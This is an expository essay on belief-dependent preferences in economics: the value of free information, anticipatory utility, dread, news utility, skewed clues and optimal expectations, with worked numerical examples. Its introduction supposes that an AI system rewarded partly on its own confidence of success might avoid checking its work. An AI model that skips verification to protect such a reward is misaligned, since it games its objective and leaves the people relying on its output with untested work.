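# Belief-dependent preferences in economics and AI systems rewarded for their own sense of success

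## Why free information normally helps a decision-maker

An agent has a belief-dependent preference when its utility depends directly on beliefs, either its own or other people's. Someone who would rather not see the result of a genetic test may have such a preference, because knowing that she will fall ill would be bad for her in addition to the illness itself. Economists have built several models of people like her, and in some of them the person does better by turning down free information. Similarly, developers train some AI systems on a reward that depends partly on the system's own grade, confidence or estimate of success, and such a reward might discourage the system from checking its work.

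In the standard theory, nobody has a reason to refuse free information, apart from a few well-understood cases. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research on people who decline information they know they could have, explains that in this view information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions, and a person who cannot use it can ignore it and be no worse off. This view rests on a short theorem, and the models of belief-dependent preference depart from that theorem at one step.

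### Utility, probability and Bayes's rule

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, such as rain this afternoon. An act is something the agent can do, such as going for a walk without a coat. The act and the state together determine the outcome, which in this example is getting wet. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, all things considered, and it can reflect concern for strangers as well as for money. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state.

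The usual reason for treating a rational agent as a maximiser of this average is a result the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that if an agent's preferences among acts meet a few coherence conditions, there is a set of probabilities and utilities under which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, so two coherent agents can disagree about them.

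Suppose a developer has a program that is correct with probability 0.7. Shipping it yields a utility of 1 if it is correct and −2 if it is faulty, and withholding it yields 0. The expected utility of shipping is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, so a developer with no further evidence ships. Now add a free test that reveals for certain whether the program is correct. The developer will ship after a good result and withhold after a bad one, which raises expected utility to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This gain of 0.6 from being able to choose after seeing the evidence is the instrumental value of the information.

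Most evidence is weaker than a perfect test. The prior is the probability an agent gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a test passes every correct program but catches only half of the faulty ones. Out of 100 programs like the developer's, 70 are correct and pass, 15 are faulty and pass, and 15 are faulty and fail. A pass therefore raises the probability that the program is correct from 0.7 to 70/85, or about 0.82, and a fail lowers it to 0. A developer who ships only after a pass can expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.4, which is 0.3 more than without the test, so even an imperfect test helps.

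### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers a single agent who maximises expected utility and can make a free observation before choosing. Such an agent never expects to do worse by observing first than by choosing at once. It expects to do strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever it observed.

For the proof, write a for an act, s for a state and e for a possible result of the observation. Let u(a, s) be the utility of the act a in the state s, and define

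g(a, e) = P(e) × Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

This is the share of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is e. An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all results, and gets the largest total that any one act can reach:

choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

An agent who observes first can pick the best act separately for each result:

choosing after = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e)

Let a* be the act that is best now. For every result e, the best act given e contributes at least as much as a* does, because a* is still available. Summing over the results gives the theorem. With the perfect test, shipping contributes 0.7 when the program is correct and −0.6 when it is faulty, while withholding contributes 0 in both cases. Choosing before the test therefore yields 0.1, the larger of 0.7 − 0.6 and 0, while choosing after it yields 0.7 + 0 = 0.7.

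Put informally, the agent can always ignore a free observation. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites the statistician David Blackwell and the decision analyst Ronald Howard for this point. Philosophers came to the theorem through a puzzle that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Suppose someone wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse and has two probabilities that it will win, one based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding and the other based on much more evidence as well. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, both figures are correct, and it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the second. I. J. Good answered with the proof above in a three-page note in 1967.

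Others made similar arguments before Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931, that a bettor's total expected gain from a series of bets is at least as large when the bettor knows more. Savage proved a version in 1954.

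### Why evidence brings no bad news on average

Before the developer runs the perfect test, there is a 0.3 chance that confidence in the program will fall by 0.7, all the way to zero. There is also a 0.7 chance that it will rise by 0.3. The two possibilities balance exactly, at 0.21 each. This holds for every observation and every agent who follows Bayes's rule, because

Σₑ P(e) P(s | e) = Σₑ P(s and e) = P(s)

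The average posterior, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the prior. An agent that trusts its prior therefore expects evidence to leave its confidence unchanged on average. If it expected evidence to lower its confidence on average, it would have reason to think its current confidence was too high and should lower it now.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a distribution of posterior beliefs "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the prior, and prove that Bayes's rule imposes no other restriction. In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a belief of 0.3 that a defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design the investigation but must report everything it finds. The best design for the prosecutor leaves the judge certain of innocence in 40 percent of cases and with a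 belief in guilt of exactly 0.5 in the other 60 percent. The judge therefore convicts in 60 percent of cases, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's choice of investigation can change the spread of the judge's possible beliefs, but their average remains 0.3.

The balance of good and bad news also explains the theorem. Let p be the developer's probability that the program is correct. Shipping is worth 3p − 2, so the best available choice is worth 0 for any p up to two thirds, and 3p − 2 above that. The graph of this value is a flat line that bends upward at two thirds. Such a function is convex, so the average of its values at several points is never lower than its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). An observation may move the developer's belief above or below 0.7, but the average of the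 possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.7. The observation can therefore raise the expected value of the best choice but cannot lower it. Skyrms shows that Ramsey's argument took this form.

A hint has value only if it can move the developer's belief across the bend at two thirds, where the decision changes. A hint that moves the belief to 0.72 or 0.68, with equal chances, always leaves it above two thirds, so the developer ships either way and the hint is worth nothing.

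| Evidence | Possible posteriors | Value of the best choice | Worth of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weak hint | 0.72 or 0.68, equally likely | 0.1 | 0 |
| Test that catches half of the faulty programs | 0.82 (chance 0.85) or 0 (chance 0.15) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Perfect test | 1 (chance 0.7) or 0 (chance 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These figures depend on the developer's payoffs, but Blackwell wanted a ranking of tests that would hold for any payoffs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counts one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses a person can achieve with the weaker experiment are also achievable with the stronger. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, which is that someone who has the results of the stronger test can imitate the weaker one by adding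 random noise. For example, the developer could reproduce the test that catches half of the faults by running the perfect test and, whenever the program turned out to be faulty, tossing a coin and recording a pass on heads. So nobody has a reason to prefer the weaker test, whatever their payoffs. Blackwell's 1951 paper established the equivalence for problems with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits two other mathematicians with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes. Having no evidence is the extreme case of noise, so the theorem about free information is a special case of Blackwell's.

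### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof assumes that free information involves no price, effort or delay. Skyrms gives an example in which ignoring delay leads to absurdity. If more free information is always available and the agent can always put off acting, an agent who accepts every offer never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after one observation, and it does not justify endless research.

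The observation must also leave the world and the agent's options as they were. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Zhang, who tested whether AI agents recognise records that they should leave unread, notes that a chemical assay may use up the only sample and that opening a message may send the sender a read receipt. In such cases the act that was best before the observation may no longer be available, and the proof fails at the step that assumes a* still is.

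The agent also has to trust its future self. Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes's rule and then pick the best act. A compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then chooses the worst option should avoid evidence. So should Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing the rocks are dangerous. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues more generally that an agent who is merely unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information. Neth thinks there are good reasons to be unsure. Skyrms also shows that the theorem still holds when an observation only shifts some probabilities without making anything certain, provided the agent regards the coming change of belief as learning. Formally, the agent's present probability for a claim, on the supposition that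 its later probability will be x, must also be x, a condition Ulysses doesn't meet.

Savage's framework also assumes that the states are independent of the agent's act, and the theorem can fail in theories that drop this assumption. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars under an opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A second box visibly holds a thousand dollars. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Skyrms supposes that the predictor first offers a free peek and is just as reliable for people who get the offer. The agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million is not there, so it declines to look. The theorem still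 holds in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about.

The best-known exception arises when other people react to what the decision-maker knows. Suppose the developer can sell the program to a buyer with the payoffs above, who will pay up to 0.1 for an untested copy. A correct copy is also worth 0.12 to the developer for private use, and a faulty one is worth nothing. Keeping the untested program is worth 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the developer sells at 0.1. Now suppose the developer runs a private test that the buyer knows about, but cannot prove the result. A developer with a correct program keeps it, since 0.12 is more than the buyer would offer. The buyer infers that only faulty programs are for sale and doesn't buy. The developer's expected utility therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.084, and it would have done better to refuse the test where the buyer could see. Bassan,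 Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *I Don't Want to Know!*, give examples in which information helps every player, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or hurts both. The only exception they make is for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and only under further conditions.

Public news can also do harm by destroying insurance. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another harvests 100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and both farmers are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the bushels they receive. Before the weather is known, they will agree to share, which guarantees each of them 50 bushels and a utility of about 7.1. If a forecaster announces the weather before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each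 farmer's expected utility before the announcement is only 5. Each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that the same holds for whole markets. When people can only exchange what they have, a risk-averse community would pay an informed outsider to stay silent until trading is over. One trader who gets the news privately still gains, as the theorem predicts. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, that trader's expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21.

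### The assumption that beliefs have no value in themselves

None of these exceptions involves an agent that cares about what it believes. In the proof, utility is u(a, s), a function of the act and the state. The agent's belief only weights the utilities, so the agent doesn't care whether it spends the afternoon with a belief of 0.7 or 0.82 as long as the same things happen. Models of belief-dependent preference add the posterior p to the utility function, making it u(a, s, p). The argument that a free observation can always be ignored then fails. An agent that looks at a bad test result and ships the program anyway has done what it would have done without looking, but it now holds a different belief, which may lower its utility.

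Adding beliefs to utility is not in itself a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the developer enjoys confidence in the program in proportion to p. Since the average posterior equals the prior, the expected enjoyment is the same with or without the test, and the test is still worth 0.6. The conclusion can change only if enjoyment is not proportional to p, for instance if a fall from 0.7 to 0 hurts disproportionately more than a rise from 0.7 to 1 pleases. The utility of belief can then curve the opposite way from the value of the best choice, and its effect may outweigh the value of the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their problem and that of a person who has preferences over beliefs and chooses what to learn. Such a person chooses the evidence, as their prosecutor does, and also holds the resulting belief, as the judge does, but cares about the belief itself and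 not only the decision it leads to.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system using a numerical reward. The system receives an input and produces an action or output, and the reward follows either at once or after many steps. The rule the system learns for choosing its actions or outputs is called a policy. In current systems the policy is usually a large neural network, whose adjustable numbers determine the probability of each possible output. For a system that writes programs, the outputs are pieces of text, and the reward might be 1 if the finished program works and 0 if it does not. Many training methods also use a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the reward still to come. A value estimate resembles expected utility, but it is only a forecast and does not ordinarily count as reward.

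During training, the system tries an output, and the training procedure compares the reward with the value estimate. It then adjusts the network to make that output more likely in similar situations if the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. Suppose the policy sometimes ships programs untested and sometimes runs the perfect test first, and the reward is the developer's payoff. Shipping untested earns 0.1 on average and testing first earns 0.7, so over many trials the policy shifts towards testing. This doesn't require the system to know any decision theory or want anything. The shift depends entirely on how the developers compute the reward, and here they compute it from what happens to the program.

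## Anticipatory utility and the fear of bad news

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress a person feels now about outcomes they expect later. It gives people a reason to refuse free information, since someone waiting for a medical result may be happier staying hopeful than learning the truth. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham included the pleasures and pains of anticipation in utility. William Stanley Jevons later argued that people accumulate goods largely because they enjoy looking forward to using them. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) turned this idea into a formal model.

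### Savouring and dread

Loewenstein calls the pleasure of looking forward to something good "savouring" and the distress of expecting something bad "dread". He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to obtain or avoid various events, after delays ranging from none to ten years. On average, the students would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for one immediately, and substantially more to avoid a 110-volt electric shock in a year than to avoid one now. People who simply discounted the future would instead want good things early and bad things late. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, although Loewenstein cites similar results from experiments with real shocks.

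In his model, an event begins at time T, lasts for a period L and yields utility u at each moment. At an earlier time t, the person feels

anticipation = (α/δ) × u × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t))

Here α measures how vividly the person can imagine the event, and δ measures how quickly the feeling weakens with distance. The feeling grows at an increasing rate as the event approaches. The value of the event today is the sum of the anticipation and the event itself, both discounted at an ordinary rate r. Delaying a pleasant event gives more time to savour it, but the event itself is then discounted more. If the event is very brief, some delay is worthwhile whenever α is greater than r. Delaying an unpleasant event gives more time to dread it, which is why someone might ask the dentist for the first available appointment.

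Dread may also be stronger than pleasant anticipation. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026), which uses economic survey data, reports that people's displeasure at the thought of future losses outweighs their pleasure at the thought of equal gains. People with a larger imbalance were more averse to risk and more impatient, perhaps because they wanted to spend less time thinking about what could go wrong.

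### Expected utility over psychological states

Everything in Loewenstein's model is certain, so there is nothing to learn. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to people who have anticipatory feelings while the outcome is uncertain. The prizes in a lottery become psychological states, such as being hopeful this month, rather than outcomes such as health and illness. In the lecture *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) explains that only the prizes change and that the axioms of expected utility remain as reasonable as before. The person still weights the utility of each possible state of mind by its probability, but that utility need not be proportional to the belief behind the state.

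Write p for the person's current probability of a good outcome and φ(p) for the anticipatory utility of holding that belief. Suppose for now that no decision depends on the evidence. A result e occurs with probability P(e) and leads to the posterior pₑ, so the two options are worth

with the evidence = Σₑ P(e) φ(pₑ)

without it = φ(p) = φ(Σₑ P(e) pₑ)

The last step holds because the average posterior equals the prior. By Jensen's inequality, if φ is concave, its average value at several points is never higher than its value at the average point, so evidence can never raise expected feeling. If φ is convex, the inequality is reversed and the person welcomes evidence. If φ is linear, the two sides are equal and the person is indifferent. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) note that, by the same reasoning, someone with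 a concave φ never prefers the more accurate of two tests when there are two possible states.

A patient has a 0.5 chance of being healthy, and their anticipatory utility is the square root of that chance. Without a test, it is √0.5, or about 0.71. A perfect test changes it to 1 or 0 with equal probability, which lowers its expected value to 0.5, a loss of about 0.21. The patient should take the test only if the treatment it makes possible adds more than 0.21 to expected utility. Since only half of such patients are ill, the treatment must add more than about 0.41 to the utility of a patient who needs it. A weak hint that moves the belief to 0.6 or 0.4 lowers expected anticipatory utility by less than 0.004.

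Caplin derives the curvature from a different assumption. He assumes that the value of hope is proportional to its strength, and that each unit of hope is worth g if the outcome is good and b if it is bad. A test that is equally likely to raise or lower the belief by d then changes expected utility by (g − b)d². The patient avoids the test if b is larger than g, that is, if having lived in hope matters more to someone who turns out to be ill. Caplin also suggests, more simply, that utility is concave in medical cases because people can live with average prospects but find extreme pessimism very hard to bear.

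The calculation above assumed that treatment does not raise the patient's hope. Chen (2026), in *Information Greenhouse*, instead applies φ to everything the patient expects later, including the effects of treatment. Suppose patients can be treated only after a test, and that treatment gives an ill patient a chance t of recovery. The patient's feeling after a bad result is then √t instead of 0. Once t exceeds about 0.17, the test no longer lowers the patient's feeling on average. A better treatment therefore makes testing more attractive both by improving the outcome and by making bad news easier to bear.

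Chen uses this model to ask what a doctor should tell a patient who may refuse a test. The doctor cannot alter the test but can choose how to disclose information about the prognosis without treatment. If extreme pessimism would keep the patient from taking the test, the best policy is to promise comforting information after a bad result. The promise must be binding, because after the test the doctor would rather frighten the patient into accepting treatment.

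A less accurate test can also be a good compromise. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, study how much accuracy a person would choose when greater accuracy improves decisions but may also cause distress. Suppose treatment adds 0.3 to an ill patient's utility and subtracts 0.3 from a healthy patient's, without affecting hope. If the patient believes the chance of being healthy is 0.5, treatment without a test adds nothing on average. A perfect test adds 0.15 by improving the decision but reduces utility from hope by 0.21, so the patient refuses it. A weaker test clears half of healthy patients with certainty and leaves everyone else with a one-third chance of being healthy. The patient accepts this test because treating everyone it doesn't clear adds 0.075 on average, while the test reduces utility from hope by only 0.024.

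### Time inconsistency

Caplin and Leahy show that anticipatory feelings may lead to time inconsistency, in which a person later wants to abandon the plan that was best at the outset. This happens because anticipation is over by the time the outcome arrives. Suppose a painful treatment, available next month, would raise a patient's chance of recovery from 0.25 to 0.49. The pain lowers utility by 0.3, recovery raises it by 1, and the patient's hope this month again adds the square root of the chance. Today, planning to have the treatment adds 0.2 in hope and 0.24 in expected recovery, for a net gain of 0.14 after the pain. Next month, the patient has already enjoyed the hope, so the treatment would bring a net loss of 0.06 and the patient refuses it.

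A patient who foresees this refusal cannot enjoy the hope today. Chen describes the solution as an equilibrium between two successive selves, in which the first correctly predicts what the second will do. The first self would pay to bind the second, for instance by leaving a deposit with the hospital. The same problem arises in Loewenstein's model, which measures delay from the present, so someone whose ideal wait is three days will want to wait another three when those are over.

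A time-inconsistent person has another reason to avoid information. Eliaz and Spiegler cite two earlier models in which people who lack self-control stay ignorant to discipline their future selves. These people avoid information because of how their future selves would act on it, whereas a patient with a concave φ may avoid a test even if it would change nothing they do.

### Utility from changes in belief

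In the models so far, a 0.5 chance of health feels the same to someone who was at 0.2 yesterday as to someone who was at 0.9. News utility depends on the change instead. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin introduced it in 2009, and Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, study a simple version. In each period t the person receives

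news utility = μ(vₜ − vₜ₋₁)

where vₜ is the utility the person then expects from the final outcome. The function μ is positive for good news and negative for bad news, and it usually gives more weight to losses than to equal gains.

Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain, and the patient starts with a 0.5 chance of health. Learning the truth moves the belief up or down by 0.5, which is worth 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on average. If the truth must come out eventually, refusing a perfect test only postpones this disutility. A partial test that first moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25 raises the total expected disutility to about 0.31, because the belief rises and falls more before the patient learns the truth. With a μ made of two straight lines like this one, people prefer to learn everything at once.

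Duraj and He show that this changes if μ has diminishing sensitivity, so that several small pieces of news have more effect in total than one large piece. Suppose news that raises the chance of winning by x is worth √x, and news that lowers it by x is worth −√x. Ann wins a prize if two coin tosses both land heads, and Bob wins unless both do. Watching the tosses one by one is worth 0 on average to both of them. Hearing only the final result is worth −0.16 on average to Ann and +0.16 to Bob. Ann therefore prefers to watch, because her good news comes in stages and her bad news comes all at once. Bob prefers to wait for the result.

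In 2015, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica proposed two further kinds of utility from changes in belief, suspense and surprise, to explain why people enjoy gradual revelations. Surprise rises with the square of the latest change in belief, and suspense with the expected square of the next one. Neither depends on whether the news is good or bad, so a person who likes surprise enjoys a sudden disappointment as much as good news of the same size.

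Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, tested these theories with 125 students. Each student picked one of three boxes, knowing how many held a $10 prize. They could learn the result immediately by having their own box opened first, or gradually by having the other two opened first, a minute apart. With one prize, opening the first of the other boxes either raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2 or reduces it to zero. With two prizes, it either lowers the chance from 2/3 to 1/2 or makes winning certain. Most students chose the gradual option with one prize, but they leaned more towards the immediate option with two.

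Utility from the level of belief cannot produce this reversal. If φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, then with one prize, immediate news is worth 1/3 and gradual news is worth (2/3)φ(1/2). With two prizes, immediate news is worth 2/3 and gradual news is worth 1/3 + (2/3)φ(1/2). In both cases immediate news is better exactly when φ(1/2) is less than 1/2, so a person should choose the same way both times. Suspense and surprise are symmetric, so they also imply the same choice in both cases. Gul and colleagues explain the result by the special weight people give to the best and worst moments of an experience. The result also fits diminishing sensitivity, because students with one prize to find are in Ann's position and those with two are in Bob's.

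### Tests that preserve hope

Another limitation of a concave φ is that it implies people never welcome information they cannot use, even if it is only partial. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, found that many people who refuse full information will accept a particular kind of partial information. Their first experiment had 700 participants, each with an even chance of winning $10. Everyone would learn the result after about half an hour. While they waited, they could do nothing about the result, but they had to choose between two sources of clues about it.

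A positively skewed clue is informative mainly when the news is good. In one version, it revealed a win half of the time when the participant had won, and otherwise lowered the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3. The mirror-image clue could reveal a loss but could only raise the chance of winning to 2/3. Given a choice between the two, 79 percent of participants took the positively skewed clue. Given a choice between full information and none, 30 percent chose none, but in a separate group offered the positively skewed clue or nothing, only 13 percent chose nothing. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* reports a similar pattern in studies of genetic testing and intelligence scores. *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"* (Gauriot, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical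 tests.

The square-root function explains only part of this. It ranks the positively skewed clue above its mirror image, but ranks having no clue above both. A function that is concave at low beliefs and convex at high ones can explain more. One example is φ(p) = 1.6p − 1.6p² + p³, which increases from 0 to 1 and changes from concave to convex at about p = 0.53.

| Evidence | Possible beliefs in a win | Expected √p | Expected 1.6p − 1.6p² + p³ |
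|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.525 |
| Positively skewed clue | 1 (chance 0.25) or 0.33 (chance 0.75) | 0.683 | 0.544 |
| Negatively skewed clue | 0 (chance 0.25) or 0.67 (chance 0.75) | 0.612 | 0.489 |
| Full information | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Someone with the second function refuses full information and the negatively skewed clue but accepts the positively skewed one. This person's attitude also depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.9, full information is worth 0.9 and no information only about 0.87, so the person prefers full information to none.

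The evidence on skewness is mixed. Most of Gul and colleagues' students chose the gradual option, which is negatively skewed when there is one prize because it can bring decisive bad news but only partial good news. Masatlioglu and colleagues reply that this experiment changed the prior along with the skewness, which makes the effect of skewness hard to isolate. Duraj and He cite a 2020 experiment by Nielsen as evidence for a preference for negative skew, while Masatlioglu and colleagues cite it as a replication of their own result. The stronger evidence favours positive skew, at least when the chance of winning is even, because Masatlioglu and colleagues compared clues that were equally informative by their measure.

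### What Eliaz and Spiegler proved

Eliaz and Spiegler asked which patterns of information choice a utility function over beliefs can explain. Their agent starts with a prior over a finite set of states, chooses a test to maximise the expected value of a continuous function u of the posterior, and updates by Bayes's rule. The model also allows the agent to act on the result, because u can include the value of the best action given each belief. Eliaz and Spiegler prove three negative results about this model.

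A person's choices among tests cannot show which beliefs they find pleasant. Adding cp to u, for any constant c, changes the value of every test by c times the prior, because the average posterior equals the prior. The ranking of tests therefore stays the same. For example, if √p is replaced with √p − 2p, certainty of illness is worth 0 and certainty of health is worth −1, so the person would rather be sure of being ill. But a perfect test at a prior of 0.5 still lowers expected utility by about 0.21, and the person makes the same choices as before. This undermines the intuition, stated by George Akerlof and William Dickens in 1982, that people choose sources likely to confirm the beliefs they desire.

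The second result concerns a patient who wants accurate tests when almost sure of being healthy but avoids them when almost sure of being ill. Suppose that whenever the patient is close enough to certain of one state, full information is at least as good as every other test. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that full information must then be at least as good as every other test at every prior. The same holds with "at least as bad" in place of "at least as good". With two states, the proof takes a few steps:

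1. Add a multiple of p and a constant to u so that u(0) = u(1) = 0. This changes no choices, and full information is now worth 0 at every prior.
2. Take any belief x between 0 and 1, and a prior close enough to 1. Some test leads from this prior to either x or 1.
3. The patient likes full information at least as well as this test, so the test is worth at most 0. Since u(1) = 0, u(x) must be at most 0 too.
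4. As x could be any belief, u is never positive, and no test at any prior can be worth more than full information.

The theorem allows a person to prefer full information to none at a belief of 0.9 but none to full information at 0.5, as with the function in the last column of the table. This is possible because, even at 0.9, the person would prefer a test that moves the belief to either 1 or 1/3 over full information. A patient who is confident of being healthy can therefore prefer the whole truth to no information while a more pessimistic patient prefers the reverse, provided the confident patient likes some hope-preserving test even more than the whole truth.

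The third result is about biased sources. Suppose a reader prefers a newspaper with a slight left-wing bias to an objective one, and an objective one to a newspaper with a slight right-wing bias. If the reader has this ranking at every prior on one side of one half, no function u can explain it, because u, adjusted as in the proof above, would have to be both positive and negative at the same belief close to certainty. Intuitively, the reader likes the left-leaning paper because it gives welcome news more often, but a Bayesian reader knows about the bias and so finds each piece of welcome news less convincing.

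Later work and some of Eliaz and Spiegler's own remarks answer part of this criticism. They point out that the second and third results depend on comparing a person's choices at many priors. These results don't affect models that explain why a patient with one particular prior refuses a test, or the use of a concave u to explain a general dislike of information. The first result still holds at a single prior, but it applies only to choices among tests. Other evidence can show which outcome a person hopes for, such as what they would pay to bring it about. Caplin also suggests collecting self-reported feelings and physiological measurements.

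Eliaz and Spiegler also considered making utility depend on both the prior and the posterior, as news utility does. They objected that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so it is unclear how far back to go. News utility avoids this problem by counting the change in beliefs in every period. Their other objection is harder to answer. No choice can show whether a person would rather reach a given posterior from one prior or another, so the researcher has to assume how the prior matters.

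They preferred to solve this by giving up Bayes's rule. In their example, a person treats every test as perfect, so a lenient test that usually reports good health raises the person's confidence on average. Choices among tests then reveal which beliefs the person likes. Models of optimal expectations go further and let people hold biased beliefs because those beliefs are pleasant.

### Curiosity and information gaps

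Curiosity works against the fear of bad news. In two of the laboratory experiments by Masatlioglu and colleagues, 70 and 78 percent of the participants who had to choose between full information and none wanted to know at once whether they had won, even though they could not use the information. A convex φ can represent this preference but does not explain it. It is also little help in explaining why people want to know the answer to a trivia question when they don't hope for one answer over another.

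According to information-gap theory, curiosity begins when a person becomes aware of a question they cannot answer. The question holds their attention and causes discomfort until they find the answer. In the theory, utility also depends on how much attention a person pays to a belief. Learning something draws attention to it, which adds to the pleasure of good news and the pain of bad news.

Attention can explain the patient whom Eliaz and Spiegler's second result rules out. Suppose a patient who believes she is healthy with probability p gets utility p − 0.5 from thinking about her health, and the discomfort of not knowing lowers her utility by 0.1. A perfect test removes this discomfort but doubles her attention to her health. Her utility is p − 0.6 without the test and averages 2(p − 0.5) with it. The test therefore adds p − 0.4, so patients take it when p is above 0.4 and refuse it when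 p is below 0.4. Utility is linear in belief at any given level of attention, so curvature does not cause the refusal. Eliaz and Spiegler's theorem does not apply because the utility of a belief depends on how much the patient thinks about it. However, attention is difficult to observe, and a researcher who can choose its effects freely could explain almost any pattern of choices.

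## Optimal expectations and the choice of pleasant beliefs

The patients in the previous models believe what the evidence supports, so they can protect a pleasant belief only by refusing evidence. Another patient might read a worrying scan and persuade herself that it means nothing. She has less need to avoid evidence because she can change the belief itself. Eliaz and Spiegler divide models of belief-dependent preference into those where the agent cares about a belief but cannot choose it directly and those where the agent chooses it.

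### Workers who play down danger

George Akerlof and William Dickens probably built the first model of chosen beliefs, in 1982. They wrote that "persons have some control over their beliefs" and drew on the psychology of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. In their model, workers have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry. They know that once in a dangerous job, they will play down the hazard to feel less afraid and may then fail to buy safety equipment.

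Suppose a job carries a 0.1 chance of an accident that would lower utility by 10. Equipment that prevents the accident will go on sale in a year and will cost 0.6. Buying it would raise expected utility by 0.4, because it removes an expected loss of 1. A worker who believes the job is safe avoids a year of fear but will not buy the equipment. This belief leaves the worker better off if the fear would have lowered utility by more than 0.4. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue that governments may need to intervene, because such workers buy too little protection.

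### Felicity and well-being

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, extended this idea to any series of decisions over time. Their model uses two sets of probabilities. The true probabilities govern what happens, and the subjective probabilities are the agent's beliefs. Write E for an average taken with the true probabilities and Ê for one taken with the subjective probabilities. The agent's happiness at time t, which Brunnermeier and Parker call felicity, is

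felicityₜ = Êₜ[U(c₁, c₂, …, c_T)]

where U is lifetime utility and c₁ to c_T are what the agent consumes in each period. Felicity includes the memory of past consumption, the enjoyment of present consumption and the anticipation of future consumption. Only the anticipation depends on beliefs about the future, so an optimist is happier now. Well-being is the average of felicity over the agent's life:

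W = E[(1/T) × Σₜ felicityₜ]

Optimal expectations are the subjective probabilities that maximize W. The outer average uses the true probabilities because W measures how happy the agent would be on average if the same life were repeated many times.

Brunnermeier and Parker place four restrictions on the subjective probabilities:

1. They sum to one.
2. None of them is negative.
3. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before.
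4. An event that is truly impossible has a subjective probability of zero.

The third restriction makes the agent's beliefs consistent over time. The agent starts with a pleasant prior and then updates it by Bayes's rule. The fourth limits how far those beliefs can depart from reality. Someone can believe that she will win the lottery if she has a ticket, but not otherwise.

The agent must also act on its beliefs. Suppose a horse has a 0.1 chance of winning, and a bet on it adds 1 to utility if the horse wins and subtracts 1 if it loses. A bettor who is certain that the horse will win gets a utility of 1 in the first period from looking forward to the winnings. In the second period, the bet brings −0.8 on average. Well-being is the average of the two, 0.1, which is better than the zero from not betting, so the optimal belief is that the horse is certain to win. The bettor has to take the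 risk to get this pleasure, because someone who doesn't bet has no winnings to look forward to.

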